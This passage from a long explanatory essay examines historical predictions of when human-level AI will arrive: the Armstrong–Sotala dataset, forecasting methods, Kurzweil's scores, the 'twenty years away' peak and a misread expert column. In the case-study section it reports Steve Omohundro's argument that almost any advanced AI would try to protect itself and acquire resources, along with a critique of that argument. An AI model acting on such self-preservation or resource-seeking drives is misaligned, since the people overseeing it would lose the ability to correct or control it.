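| Other | 19 | 29% |

On his own page he gives 29 for the last group, which must be a mistake for 19, because 29 would bring the total to 75 instead of 65. He also writes that the first three groups make up about 70% of the forecasts, and the 46 forecasts in those groups are 71% of 65 but only 61% of 75. He may have copied a percentage into a list of counts, since 19 is 29% of 65.

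The futurists met on mailing lists such as Extropy Chat and SL4, where they discussed transhumanism (the use of technology to overcome human biological limits) and the idea of a technological singularity. Those who weren't on the lists were in regular contact with people who were. They had heard each other's arguments, so their forecasts are not independent. A rule against duplicates wouldn't remove any of them, because they are different people.

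A standard formula gives a sense of how much this could matter. If *n* forecasts all have the same correlation *r* with one another, their average is only as informative as the average of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

independent forecasts. With 18 forecasts and a correlation of 0.3, that is 18 / 6.1, or about three. The 0.3 is invented, and the true correlation could be much lower. But even a modest amount of shared thinking can make a group of 18 count for far fewer.

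Kruel's interviewees were more varied. They included the mathematician Timothy Gowers, the early AI scientist Nils Nilsson, the historian Richard Carrier, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind. Kruel, a transhumanist, asked them roughly the same questions, so Muehlhauser was tempted to treat the interviews as a survey. AI Impacts classes them as between statements and surveys, and includes them in its data for both.

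Including Kruel's interviews seems inconsistent with AI Impacts' decision to remove survey summaries, because his interviewees didn't bring up the subject themselves. According to AI Impacts, he asked for the years by which they would give AI a 10%, 50% and 90% chance, assuming favourable political and economic conditions and no global catastrophe. He also asked about AI that was roughly as good as people at science, mathematics, engineering and programming, which might come before AI that matches them at everything. There is a good case for keeping the interviews, since each entry is one named person's forecast with clearly stated probabilities. But without them only 42 forecasts are left, which is a very small dataset for studying what people say about AI unprompted.

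Muehlhauser thinks the make-up of the list reflects who compiled it. The Singularity Institute, which hired the compilers, also created LessWrong, the forum where most of Kruel's interviews appeared. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute, had been very active on Extropy Chat. The two largest named groups were thus the ones the compilers could find most easily. People with other social networks, such as in machine learning, might have found a fairly different set of forecasts.

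The collection probably includes many predictions by futurists partly because futurists publish more dates than other people do. But Muehlhauser came across several qualifying forecasts that weren't in the collection, even though he was mostly reading histories of AI rather than searching for omissions. He suspected that further reading would uncover many more.

A second, independent search would give a rough idea of how many forecasts the first one missed. Suppose it found 40 forecasts, and 20 of them were already among the 65. The first search would then have found half of those 40, and if it had also found half of all forecasts, the total would be about 130. This estimate would be too low if the two teams knew the same people, because they would tend to find the same forecasts.

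### Why 1,300 predictions are not a bigger dataset

Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, a report on a survey of machine learning researchers, cite a much larger total, an AI Impacts count of around 1,300 public predictions "as of 2018". They say it covers both individual statements and surveys. The count dates from 2015 or earlier, since it appears in AI Impacts' *Predictions of Human-Level AI Timelines* (2015).

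Of the 1,300 predictions, 888 are answers to a single informal online poll and about 350 are answers to other surveys. Only 65 are not survey answers, and that figure again counts Kruel's interviews as individual statements. The larger total therefore adds no published statements to those in the edited dataset.

Pooling all 1,300 predictions to look for patterns would also be a bad idea. The 2007 poll accounts for 68% of them, and AI Impacts knows little about its participants except that they were acquaintances of someone enthusiastic about AGI. The pooled median would be roughly the 650th date in order. Even if the other 412 predictions were all earlier than every answer in the poll, or all later, the median would still fall between the poll's 27th and 73rd percentiles. Adding ten more published statements would hardly change it.

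A total like this also grows whenever someone runs a large survey. A 2023 survey of AI researchers had 1,714 participants, more than the number of predictions in the 2015 count.

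## How did the predictors reach their dates, and does the method matter?

One person may predict AI in 2040 by extending a graph of computer speeds, while another may choose the same year based on a feeling. If some methods worked better than others, readers could give more weight to dates from the better methods before knowing which dates were right. Armstrong and Sotala therefore classified predictions by method as well as by type.

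### Six methods, and two labels for the rest

A causal model predicts what will happen from the facts of a situation and the causes involved. Physics works this way, but people who predict AI rarely understand the causes well enough. Kurzweil tried to build such a model in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He proposed a law to explain why evolution, technology and computing all speed up, and used it to estimate the time left until the "Singularity", a point of runaway technological change.

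A non-causal model extends a trend without explaining it. The best-known example is Moore's law. In 1965 Gordon Moore noticed that the number of components on a chip was doubling about every year, and projected that this would continue for another ten years.

Predictors who take the outside view group similar cases and assume that a new case will follow the same pattern. The economist Robin Hanson treats the growth of the human brain, hunting, farming and industry as a series of revolutions, and uses their timing to estimate when the next one will come. He expects AI or simulated human brains to cause it. His method is also a non-causal model because it extends a trend, but it counts as an outside view because it puts such different events in one series. Armstrong and colleagues note that forecasters rarely justify these groupings beyond saying that the cases look alike.

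A philosophical argument reasons from general principles about minds or machines. In 1961 the philosopher John Lucas argued that AI is impossible, using a theorem by the logician Kurt Gödel. For any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic, one can write a sentence that amounts to "this system cannot prove this sentence". The system can't prove it, but Lucas thought that people can see it is true, and he concluded that no machine can match a human mind. Armstrong and Sotala reply that nobody has written down the equivalent sentence for a human being, so we can't be sure people would recognise that it is true. They also say the argument tacitly assumes that a program on a real computer is more like an ideal logical system than like a person, who can hold inconsistent beliefs and still function. Lucas's argument gives no date, and the most they could get from it was a weaker prediction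 that self-reference will cause problems for people building advanced AI.

A prediction rests on expert authority when its only support is an expert's judgement. Good's 1962 prediction is an example, since Armstrong and Sotala cite it as one based on feeling alone. They say the same of Armstrong's own 2007 prediction, but it is closer to non-expert authority because Armstrong counted himself as a non-expert. Non-expert authority also covers experts who speak outside their field, such as physicists and chief executives.

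The dataset has two more labels, "restatement" and "unclear". The 2012 paper doesn't define them, but a restatement is presumably a prediction that repeats an earlier one, as when Minsky repeated McCarthy's range of years in 1981.

Each label has its own column in the spreadsheet, so one prediction can have several. Kurzweil's book uses all six methods. He puts evolution, technology and computing into one category (outside view), offers a law to explain all three (causal model) and uses Moore's law as an input (non-causal model). Readers also have to trust his expertise (expert authority). Armstrong and colleagues add that he makes philosophical points through a fictional character, Molly, describing her life over the coming century. They regard him as an expert on computers but not on evolution or cosmology, so part of his law rests on non-expert opinion.

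### Enough computing power, therefore AI

Armstrong and Sotala found a group of predictions that follow the same steps:

1. The human brain performs a certain number of operations per second.
2. Computers are getting faster at a steady rate, and will reach that number in a certain year.
3. Human-level AI will therefore arrive in about that year.

Some versions use the number of neurons or synapses in the brain instead of its speed.

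The first two steps need only simple arithmetic. If the brain is *B* times as fast as today's computers, and computers double in speed every *d* years, they will catch up in

*d* × log₂(*B*) years.

If *B* is 1,000 and *d* is 1.5, that takes about 15 years. An error in the estimate of the brain's speed has little effect on the date. If the brain is ten times as fast as the forecaster thought, computers need another 3.3 doublings, which adds five years.

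But the third step doesn't follow from the other two. A computer as fast as a brain still needs a program, and somebody has to know how to write it. The missing premise is that people will be able to build AI without new insight once the hardware exists. Armstrong and Sotala say forecasters often leave this out. If the premise is false, the date could be wrong by any number of years, and better measurements of the brain wouldn't help.

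The missing premise also makes the method harder to classify. Armstrong and colleagues point out that someone has to judge how much computing power is enough for AI. A prediction that looks like a trend model can therefore depend on expert judgement at its most important step.

In May 2023 the research group Epoch released the Direct Approach, a model of when "transformative AI" might arrive, meaning AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did. According to *XPT forecasts on (some) Direct Approach model inputs*, the model estimates the computing power needed by extrapolating neural scaling laws, which describe how AI systems improve as developers train them with more computation. It also accounts for investment and better algorithms. Its default settings give a median date of 2036, though Epoch's staff did not present this as their overall view. The argument is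 more complete than the older ones because it includes evidence that more computation produces better systems, but it still assumes that this trend will continue until transformative AI arrives.

### Hard work and insight

Armstrong and Sotala call work "grind" if it will succeed given enough time and money. Other problems need insight, a new idea that routine effort cannot guarantee.

They think people predict grind fairly well. Project managers are often good at estimating how long a project will take, as long as they aren't directly involved in it. Publishers tend to be too optimistic about when a video game will come out, but their dates are rarely absurd, even though much of the work is creative. Moore's law may be the extreme case, in which the efforts of many engineers average out to steady growth.

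Their example of insight is the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture closely connected to how prime numbers are distributed. It was still unproved when they wrote, and they saw no good way to estimate when someone would prove it. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, proved it in November 2026 with the company's model Claude.

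AI was even harder to predict in one respect, because mathematicians knew exactly what they had to prove, while nobody knew which insights AI would need, or how many. Armstrong and Sotala add that this would matter less if any of several insights could lead to AI on its own. Suppose there are five such insights, each with a 2% chance of being discovered in any given year. If any one of them is enough, the average wait is about 10 years. If AI needs all five, the average wait is about 114 years. Two forecasters who agree on how fast research produces insights could therefore still differ by a century on when AI will arrive.

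Armstrong and colleagues treat the distinction between grind and insight as a matter of degree. They think that assuming grind is enough makes a prediction more reliable only if the forecaster makes a good case for that assumption, and that very few do. One exception is Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's 2008 study of whole brain emulation, the plan to scan a human brain and simulate it on a computer. If the copy were detailed enough, nobody would need to work out how the brain produces thought.

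### Imagining a different history

The assumptions behind a trend are hard to examine because the forecaster may give none except that the trend will continue. Armstrong and Sotala proposed testing this kind of model with a "counterfactual resiliency check". One imagines that history had gone slightly differently, in some way that the model ignores, and asks whether the model would still have held.

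Hanson's model does badly on this test. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that the climate could have confined early humans to certain regions, which would have changed when farming began. The ancient Greeks might have started a slower industrial revolution, or Europe might have had little coal and industrialised later. Any of these changes would alter the model's input dates, and so the date it gives for AI. The model's date also doesn't depend on how hard AI is to build. If human brains were much easier to scan, people might simulate them sooner, but the model would still give the same date.

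Moore's law does much better. No single company, material or chip design seems to have been essential to the growth, which has continued through several changes of technology. Armstrong and Sotala conclude that the growth depends mainly on having a market economy and avoiding major catastrophes. The Soviet Union provides a rough check on the first condition. According to Armstrong and colleagues, some people argue that Soviet computers didn't follow Moore's law, and it is more certain that Russian computers fell far behind Western ones.

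The test depends on which alternative histories seem plausible, and people can reasonably disagree about that. Farming began independently in several parts of the world within a few thousand years of the end of the last ice age, so its timing may have been less accidental than it seems. The test may also favor Moore's law unfairly. A large asteroid in 1985 would have ended the trend, but it doesn't count against the law because it would have been a catastrophe. Hanson could ask for similar exceptions. Moore's law also had many more data points, roughly 25 doublings compared with Hanson's handful of revolutions.

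Armstrong and Sotala use the test to find out what people are really disagreeing about, and don't claim that it can refute a model. For example, someone who thinks that Protestantism was both a historical fluke and essential to the industrial revolution can't also accept Hanson's model, in which the date of that revolution was inevitable. Passing the test is only limited evidence for a prediction. However robust Moore's law is, it only describes computers, so a forecaster who uses it to predict when AI will arrive still needs a premise connecting computers to AI.

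### Five famous predictions

In their 2014 paper, Armstrong and colleagues used these ideas to assess five well-known predictions. The table gives the methods they listed for each one. They renamed expert authority "expert judgement".

| Prediction | Methods | Verdict of Armstrong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Dartmouth proposal, 1955 | Expert judgement, outside view | Plausible at the time, but very wrong |
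| Hubert Dreyfus, 1965 | Outside view, non-expert judgement, philosophical argument | Mostly right, but overconfident |
| John Searle, 1980 | Philosophical argument, expert judgement | Two implied predictions correct, one too early to judge |
| Ray Kurzweil, 1999 | Expert judgement, causal model, non-causal model, philosophical argument | Good predictions for 2009, poor self-assessment |
| Steve Omohundro, 2008 | Philosophical argument, expert judgement | Good as a warning, unproven as a forecast |

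The Dartmouth proposal was a plan for the 1956 summer workshop that gave AI its name. McCarthy, Minsky, Shannon and the IBM engineer Nathaniel Rochester wanted ten people to spend two months trying to make machines use language, form concepts and improve themselves. The four were used to solving hard problems by building simple models and improving them, and Armstrong and colleagues suggest that they expected this to work again. In 1955 their estimate would have seemed the most reliable available, but the problems turned out to be far harder than they thought. Still, calling the proposal "very wrong" is a little harsh, because it promised only a "significant advance" on one or more of the problems.

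Dreyfus had no background in AI. In *Alchemy and AI*, he argued that the field kept repeating a cycle of early success, grand claims and disappointment. He also thought computers would struggle with ambiguous language and context. Armstrong and colleagues find much of this remarkably accurate for 1965, but they think he went too far in suggesting that computers were near their limit. Muehlhauser reads Dreyfus's claim about that limit more narrowly. Trusting the experts over Dreyfus would have been a mistake, but Armstrong and colleagues don't recommend trusting outsiders in general, because most outsiders' predictions are wrong.

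Searle and Omohundro didn't predict when AI would arrive. Searle's Chinese Room argument doesn't even limit what a machine could do, so Armstrong and colleagues looked for predictions in the intuitions behind it. They found three:

- Philosophical work on the nature of understanding may help people design AI.
- AI built from symbols and logical rules, the main approach in 1980, will fail because its designers wrongly think that simple programs understand things.
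- A project that uses brain-like components is more likely to succeed than one that copies only what the mind does.

They count the first two as correct because AI research moved away from the symbolic approach. But they already knew about that shift when they worked out what Searle's argument implied, which makes the success less impressive.

Omohundro, an AI researcher, argued that almost any advanced AI would try to protect itself and gain resources, even if its designers had only programmed it to play chess well. Armstrong and colleagues accept that an AI could develop such drives, but think the stronger claim, that it very probably would, needs further assumptions. For example, many people don't want to become more rational, and turn down powerful careers. Armstrong and colleagues consider Omohundro's argument most useful as a simplified model, like economists' supply and demand curves.

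Kurzweil is the only one of the five whose predictions Armstrong and colleagues scored. Nine volunteers made 531 assessments of his predictions for 2009, counting a prediction as true if it had come true by 2011. They rated 27% true and 15% weakly true, and could not classify 11%. One volunteer made almost a third of the assessments, but giving each volunteer equal weight changes the figures by only about one percentage point. Armstrong and colleagues call the combined 42% impressive because many of the predictions were quite specific. Reviews that Kurzweil commissioned scored him at 102 out of 108 (94%) and 127 out of 147 (86%).

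Some of this gap may come from how Kurzweil worded his predictions. A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil: the results* pointed out that readers who misunderstand a prediction will probably judge it false, which lowers the score. The result for a vague prediction depends on how charitable the reader is.

His predictions for 2019, from the same book, did much worse. When 34 volunteers assessed 105 of them, more than half of the ratings were plain "false". The volunteers all agreed on only five predictions. They rated all five false, and all five were about virtual reality or lifelike communication at a distance. A separate check of a Wikipedia list of his predictions put his accuracy at 7%. Scores can differ this much partly because many predictions have several parts. If a prediction has three independent parts, each with a 70% chance of being right, the chance that all three are right is 34%.

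Armstrong and colleagues concluded that predictions from models were better than those from expert intuition alone, and that people should trust Kurzweil's model more than his judgement. Their five case studies are weak evidence for this. Only Kurzweil's was a timeline prediction, and his 42% score for 2009 reflects his judgement as well as his model, because Moore's law can't predict how people will use faster computers. Nobody scored a forecaster who used a different method on the same questions, so there is no score to compare his with. Armstrong and Sotala cite better evidence from other fields, where researchers found that simple models often outperform the experts whose criteria they use. But those researchers could check the models against known outcomes, which nobody could do for human-level AI.

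### Does giving reasons change the date?

The dataset allows one comparison by method, between the 62 predictions labelled "expert authority" and the 33 without that label. Armstrong and Sotala mistakenly published it as a comparison of experts and non-experts.

Predictions with and without the label look similar. Excluding dates beyond 2100, the standard deviation is 26 years for predictions with the label and 27 years for the rest. Of the 62 predictions with the label, 21 (34%) put AI 16 to 25 years away, compared with 13 of the other 33 (39%).

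There are too few predictions to rule out a large difference. The gap between 34% and 39% has a margin of error of about ±20 percentage points, even if one treats every prediction as independent. Two groups can also have similar standard deviations but different dates. One could centre on 2030 and the other on 2060, both with a standard deviation of 26 years.

A more basic problem is that the label may reveal little about how people reached their dates. Grace points out that five people, including Kurzweil, each have at least one entry with the label and at least one without it. Kurzweil's prediction doesn't change much whether or not he mentions computer hardware. She therefore thinks that whether someone gives reasons on a particular occasion is probably fairly random.

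The label also seems to cover both experts who gave no reasons and non-experts who relied on experts. The remaining predictions include those of experts who gave reasons and of most non-experts, along with some restatements and unclear cases.

Putting predictors in the wrong group can hide a real difference between the groups. Suppose that people who use models expect AI in 30 years on average, and people who use intuition expect it in 40. If there are equal numbers of each and 70% of each group are labelled correctly, the two labelled groups will average 33 and 37 years, so the gap shrinks from ten years to four. If only half are labelled correctly, both groups will average 35 years and the gap will disappear.

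The similar spread therefore doesn't show whether models work any better or worse than intuition. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning some forecasters to build a model and others to use intuition, on questions that will be answered within a few years.

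## What dates did people predict, and is AI always twenty years away?

The most common prediction in the original data, whatever method people used, is that AI is about twenty years away. Of the 95 timeline predictions, 34 (36%) put AI 16 to 25 years away, 12 put it more than 75 years away, and the other 49 fall elsewhere within 75 years. The 16-to-25-year range therefore has more than three predictions for each year of distance, while the rest of the span up to 75 years has fewer than one.

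In *AI timeline predictions*, Armstrong says the predictions taper off gradually after the peak, apart from a slight rise at 50 years. Of the predictions other than the 12 longest, about 40% fall in the peak, and half put AI 15 to 30 years away.

Those longest predictions make the mean useless. Predicted dates can be arbitrarily far in the future but not in the past, so extreme predictions can only make the mean later. Grace (2015), in *Update on all the AI predictions*, left the prediction of 3012 off her chart of the edited data.

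The mean can also be misleading in surveys. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked the hundred most cited living AI scientists for the year by which human-level AI had a 90% chance of existing. According to Muehlhauser, the median answer was 2070 and the mean was 2168, about a century later than the typical scientist's answer.

### The sweet spot

The popular explanation for the peak is that predicting such a date helps the predictor's reputation. In Armstrong and Sotala's version, the date is near enough for predictors to get credit for relevant work, but too far off for anyone to prove them wrong during their current careers.

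In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom calls two decades a "sweet spot" for people predicting radical change. Carrigan (2023) quotes the passage in *Two decades as the sweet spot for prognosticators of radical change*. Bostrom mentions attention and careers, but he also gives a more respectable reason. Most technologies that will have a big impact in five or ten years are already in limited use, and those that will reshape the world in under fifteen probably exist as laboratory prototypes. Twenty years leaves time for a string of breakthroughs that people can only vaguely imagine, so it may be about the shortest honest estimate for a machine that has no prototype.

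The career explanation also doesn't fit everyone. A researcher of 50 can safely predict AI in twenty years, but one who is 35 will still be working when the date arrives. If people were protecting their careers, younger predictors should give later dates, yet predictors' ages and their predicted times to AI are almost unrelated in the edited data.

In a comment on *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, Grace asked whether twenty years would be the best choice for someone who didn't care about the truth. She worried that it is tempting to invent a motive to fit whatever dates people give. Another commenter compared AI forecasters with economists at banks, many of whom think explicitly about making an impact and having a defensible position. The economists' long-term forecasts look about five years ahead, and the commenter had never seen one beyond ten, so much the same motives apparently go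 with a much shorter horizon at banks.

Armstrong also changed the range to fit the data. The graph didn't quite support the usual 20 to 30 years, so the paper tested 15 to 25 years on the same predictions. A range chosen because it contains a peak will always contain one, so a real test would need new predictions.

### What else would produce a peak?

People who predict AI in about 20 years may simply be saying what they believe. The median time to AI in AI Impacts' edited data is 30 years. A group's honest guesses might have the same median, with about two-thirds of them within a factor of two (15 to 60 years). If those guesses follow a log-normal curve, which is a bell curve in ratios instead of years, the most common guess is about 19 years, because the short guesses fall within a few years of each other while the long ones spread over many. About 24% of the group would say 16 to 25 years,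 without anyone favouring that range.

In the original data, 36% of predictions fall in this range, so the curve explains much of the peak but not all of it. The margin of error on the 36% is about ±10 percentage points, which would normally rule out 24%. But that calculation treats the 95 predictions as independent and the range as fixed in advance, and neither assumption holds for Armstrong's data.

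The excess mostly disappears in the edited data. For AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?*, Armstrong counted those predictions again using minPY dates, the latest that people could have meant. He found that 36% were 10 to 25 years ahead and 22% were more than 75 years ahead. The 36% matches the earlier share, but it covers a range 1.5 times as wide. The imaginary group would have about 34% in that range.

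The imaginary group has too few distant guesses, with only 9% beyond 75 years, compared with 22% of the real predictions. Stretching the curve to match that 22% would lower its share in the 10-to-25-year range to about 26%. With at most about 65 predictions, even the gap between 26% and 36% could be due to chance. Armstrong still saw a clear tendency to predict 10 to 25 years in most of the groups he looked at.

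People's preference for round numbers probably contributes to the peak as well. The peak includes both 20 and 25 years, and the small rise at 50 years seems to have the same cause. People also like round calendar years. A commenter on *AI timeline predictions* who redrew Armstrong's graph noticed that early predictions clustered around 2000 and that four predictions were for 2200.

When many people predict the same date within a short period, they can easily seem to favor the same number of years away. For example, anyone who repeated Kurzweil's date of 2029 between 2004 and 2013 was predicting AI in 16 to 25 years. Most predictions in the edited data were made within twenty years of one another, so if people had favored dates around 2030, the data would look much as if they had habitually said "twenty years".

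The coding may also add to the peak, and not only in how it treats phrases like "within thirty years". The midpoint rule turns "ten to thirty years" into 20, even if the speaker meant only that they had no idea. Counting several predictions from the same person may add to the peak as well. By Armstrong's rules, Good's predictions from 1959, 1962 and 1970 put AI 21, 16 and 24 years away.

These explanations can all be partly true, but they lead one to expect different things.

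| Explanation | What one would expect to find |
|---|---|
| Protecting a career | Later dates from people with more working years left, and different answers in private |
| Round numbers | Many predictions of exactly 20 or 25 years, and few of 19 or 23 |
| A popular date, such as 2029 | A time to AI that shrinks by a year every year |
| Midpoint coding | No peak among statements that name a single year |
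| Having no idea | A similar peak for other technologies that nobody yet knows how to build |
| Sincere belief | People who keep to their date when asked again, and will bet on it |

Muehlhauser suggests collecting old forecasts of intercontinental missiles, space flight, self-driving cars and quantum computers, if enough of them exist. An audience member proposed something similar after Armstrong's talk at the 2012 Singularity Summit. Armstrong replied that it was a very good idea but he hadn't done it, mainly because he had no convenient database for any other field (*How We're Predicting AI*, 2012).

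Without such tests, nobody can say how much of the peak comes from bias. Armstrong and Sotala called their own figures "weak evidence" that experts prefer the range. They meant only the predictions they classed as expert, but the total of 34 in 95 doesn't depend on that classification. Two years later, Armstrong and colleagues called the same peak a "strong tendency", although they had no new data. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) seems closer to the truth. It finds weak evidence that people tend to say around 20 years, and little evidence that a bias causes this.

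### If experts disagree, how wrong must they be?

Armstrong and Sotala put more weight on how far apart the dates are. They note that predictions commonly differ by fifty years, and they call this strong evidence that experts are not predicting well.

They reason that we listen to experts because training and experience should lead them to correct views. If other people with the same training reach the opposite conclusion, the training can't be what settled the matter. We can dismiss a few dissenters as a fringe, but not large numbers of experts on each side. Outsiders have no special skill at telling which expert is right, so they then need some objective way to choose, such as a track record.

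The size of the error follows from simple arithmetic. If one expert says 2030 and another says 2080, the best case for the pair is that AI arrives in 2055, when both are wrong by 25 years. In any other year, at least one of them is wrong by more. For a whole group,

average squared error = (standard deviation of the dates)² + (error of the group's mean)².

Armstrong and colleagues found that the predicted dates, excluding those beyond 2100, had a standard deviation of 26 years. Even if the mean of those dates were exactly right, the typical error (the square root of the average squared error) would be 26 years. Expertise therefore can't guarantee a prediction accurate to within a decade or two.

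But the standard deviation doesn't measure the last term in the formula, the error of the group's mean. That mean can be accurate or wrong however much the individual predictions differ. AI Impacts points out that predictions spread over a century must often be inaccurate individually, but may still be informative together. Muehlhauser adds that experts could have agreed that AI was at least a century away, so the fact that they didn't is informative.

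The argument also treats the predictions as competing answers to one question, which they may not be. Someone who said "twenty years" in 1960 predicted 1980, and someone who said it in 2010 predicted 2030. At least one of them must be wrong by 25 years or more, but the second person had seen fifty more years of AI research, so the gap between their dates doesn't show that experts with the same evidence disagree.

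Forecasters may also have meant different things by AI. Grace found that some had in mind a nearly perfect replica of a human, while others meant software that could undercut a human worker without resembling one. Some required consciousness, and some required that the machine cost no more than a person. In Kruel's interviews, Nils Nilsson changed the question to when AI could do about 80% of human jobs. The AI researcher Pei Wang took the question to be about machines that process information on roughly the same principles as people, even if the machines behave differently.

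Armstrong told his audience that he had kept any prediction "in the vicinity of an AGI", because there were too few to divide into categories. Mixing categories is a more serious problem than the different decades, because dates for different events can't be meaningfully combined. If one person predicts software that does most jobs by 2030, and another predicts a machine that thinks like a human by 2080, both can be right.

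Müller and Bostrom avoided much of this trouble by asking all the scientists, in a single survey, about a machine that matches or beats a typical person in "most human professions". The scientists' answers for the year by which AI had a 50% chance of existing still had a standard deviation of 110 years. A few very distant answers may account for much of that, but the standard deviation was 33 years even for the year with a 10% chance. The scientists may have understood "most human professions" differently, but it's hard to believe this explains all the disagreement.

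### How far apart can two reasonable forecasts be?

Coding a forecast as a single year also leaves out how unsure the forecaster was. Good's 1970 forecast, as quoted in Muehlhauser (2016), allowed ten years either way. Armstrong said in 2012 that his own 80% range was something like 5 to 100 years. Muehlhauser's 70% range in 2015 was about 10 to 120 years, and he thought he might easily say 15 to 90 if asked again. The midpoint rule would turn Armstrong's range into 2064 and Muehlhauser's into 2080. On a graph they would seem to disagree by 16 years, although their ranges overlap from 2025 to 2112.

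Much larger gaps are possible. Take two invented forecasters, A and B, whose medians are 25 and 75 years from now. Both are very unsure, and give an 80% chance that the true wait is between a quarter of their median and four times their median. With log-normal curves, they give these chances that AI will have arrived:

| Years from now | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20% | 3% |
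| 25 | 50% | 15% |
| 50 | 74% | 35% |
| 75 | 85% | 50% |
| 100 | 90% | 60% |
| 300 | 99% | 90% |

Forecaster A's 80% range runs from about 6 to 100 years, and forecaster B's from about 19 to 300. Their probability curves cross at about 43 years and share about 60% of their area. Both ranges include the period from 19 to 100 years from now, and each forecaster gives about a 50% chance that AI will arrive then.

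If AI arrives in 30 years, B's median prediction will be 45 years too late. But B gave a 20% chance of AI arriving within 30 years, so the error wouldn't show that B was overconfident. Forecasters are overconfident if the truth falls outside their 80% ranges much more than one time in five.

If A and B had each said "give or take ten years", their ranges wouldn't overlap, and at least one would have to miss the actual date. But their disagreement doesn't show that either is overconfident unless we know how wide their ranges are, and most statements in the dataset don't give a range.

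Armstrong advised widening the ranges in both directions, since a crucial insight could also arrive tomorrow. He cited Anders Sandberg's work on whole brain emulation, which he considered the best timeline forecasting available because it broke the problem into parts. Sandberg ran simulations under three scenarios, and the possible dates covered the whole century. Armstrong argued that most other timeline predictions should be at least as uncertain.

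## Did experts predict different dates from non-experts?

Armstrong and Sotala claimed that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's, but this claim came from a misread spreadsheet column. AI Impacts later sorted predictors by the work they did and found that people who specialised in AGI expected AI to arrive much earlier than other AI researchers did. This result is uncertain because the groups were small.

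### Why expertise might not help

Armstrong and Sotala had reasons to doubt the experts before comparing any dates. In 1992 the psychologist James Shanteau described the features of a task that tend to make experts good or bad at it, and they combined these features with later work by Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein.

| Experts tend to do well when | Experts tend to do badly when |
|---|---|
| what they are judging stays the same | it keeps changing |
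| they judge things | they judge behaviour |
| they agree on what they are looking at | they disagree on it |
| the problem is fairly predictable | the problem is less predictable |
| people expect some errors | people expect few errors |
| the task repeats | the task is unique |
| they get feedback | they get no feedback |
| they can analyse the problem objectively | they have only subjective analysis |
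| they can split the problem into parts | they can't split it |
| tools for making the decision are common | such tools are rare |

Feedback is among the most important influences on how well experts perform, and most people who predict when AI will arrive don't get it. Experts do best when they find out immediately whether a guess was right, and much worse when they find out late or never.

Armstrong and Sotala think only one condition clearly favours AI forecasters, that people expect them to make some errors. Some of the other conditions are hard to apply. For instance, Armstrong and Sotala weren't sure whether predicting human-level AI means judging a thing or judging behaviour.

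The conditions apply to individual tasks as well as whole fields, so forecasters can improve the conditions they work under. They can divide the problem into parts, practise on related questions that have quick answers, or publish predictions about earlier milestones and check the results. Armstrong and Sotala credited Kurzweil, Hanson and Waltz with better approaches of this kind, but found that surprisingly many predictors didn't use them.

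All this is a reason to expect experts' dates to be inaccurate, but not to expect them to match other people's. Researchers who never get feedback can still pick up a shared view from their teachers and colleagues, and that view could be wrong in a way that outsiders' views are not. So similar dates would have been weak evidence for the theory, and different dates wouldn't have refuted it.

### The 2012 comparison

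In *AI timeline predictions*, Armstrong classed 62 of the predictors as experts, meaning people with some expertise in a field relevant to AI, and the other 33 as amateurs, such as journalists and writers. The full paper used the same split and found that 21 of the experts (34%) and 13 of the non-experts (39%) predicted that AI was 16 to 25 years away. Armstrong and Sotala called the graphs of the two groups' predicted times to AI "almost identical". They took this as a strong hint that both groups reached their dates by similar psychological processes, in which case the experts' training contributed little.

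Armstrong noticed in August that the two groups' graphs differed slightly. The amateurs' graph lacked the small rise at 50 years, and amateurs were relatively more likely to put AI over 75 years away. Of the seven predictions in the dataset for dates after 2100, three came from supposed experts (5% of that group) and four from supposed amateurs (12%), but a difference based on seven predictions could easily be due to chance.

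One commenter on *AI timeline predictions* decided to ignore everyone's predictions as "pure noise". Another replied that people who distrust the experts usually trust their own guess instead, which is no more reliable, and that they should widen their range of dates in both directions. Armstrong and Sotala similarly wrote that every problem with expert opinion also applies to non-experts, and that there was no reason to trust non-experts in the first place.

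### The missing column

Grace found the mistake while using the data for other work at AI Impacts. When a reader asked how, she said she didn't remember well, but guessed that she had wanted to repeat the comparison on the edited data and had looked for the column that showed who was an expert.

The public spreadsheet had no column recording whether a predictor was an expert. One of its eight columns for methods was "expert authority", for predictions supported only by expert judgement. The 62 predictions with that label matched the number of experts in the paper, and the remaining 33 matched the number of non-experts. Grace could find no other column that might have recorded expertise. Sotala, who had categorised the data, suggested that the paper must have used the "expert authority" label to identify experts.

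There is little reason to doubt Grace's explanation. The numbers would be very unlikely to match if Armstrong and Sotala had used a different list of experts, and both accepted her explanation.

The mistake put many people in the wrong group. The five people with several entries, including Kurzweil and Brooks, appeared in both groups, so the comparison was partly between the same people. Ben Goertzel and Marcus Hutter, who both work on AGI, counted as non-experts, as did Kevin Warwick, a professor of cybernetics. The journalist Brad Darrach counted as an expert.

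Without checking every entry, Grace thought that about ten of the 95 "expert" or "non-expert" labels were obviously doubtful. If five people in each group belonged in the other, 92% of the "experts" and 85% of the "non-experts" were labeled correctly. Any real difference between the groups' averages would then shrink to about 77% of its true size (0.92 + 0.85 − 1), so a gap of 18 years would look like 14. Ten wrong labels would therefore not hide a large difference. The true number could be higher, though, and Grace didn't think one could learn much about experts from the result.

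She said a proper comparison would be straightforward and delayed her post, hoping to do one. She eventually published without it so that nobody else would rely on the mistake in the meantime.

Some copies of the paper were never corrected. It appears with its original numbers and conclusion as a chapter in *Beyond Artificial Intelligence* (Romportl, Zackova and Kelemen, 2015), a Springer book based on the Pilsen conference. The hardcover came out in August 2014, 21 months before Grace's post, so it couldn't have mentioned the mistake. A softcover followed in September 2016, four months after the post. The electronic text has no note about the error next to the claim. Grace and Sotala each posted a correction online, and the institute added its note to an old newsletter, but someone who reads only the book could easily miss all three.

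### Would the right labels have been enough?

Even if every label had been right, the 2012 comparison could not have shown that experts and non-experts were alike. The gap between the two shares is 5.5 percentage points before rounding, and its margin of error of about 20 points comes from a standard formula. For shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ in groups of size *n*₁ and *n*₂, the margin is

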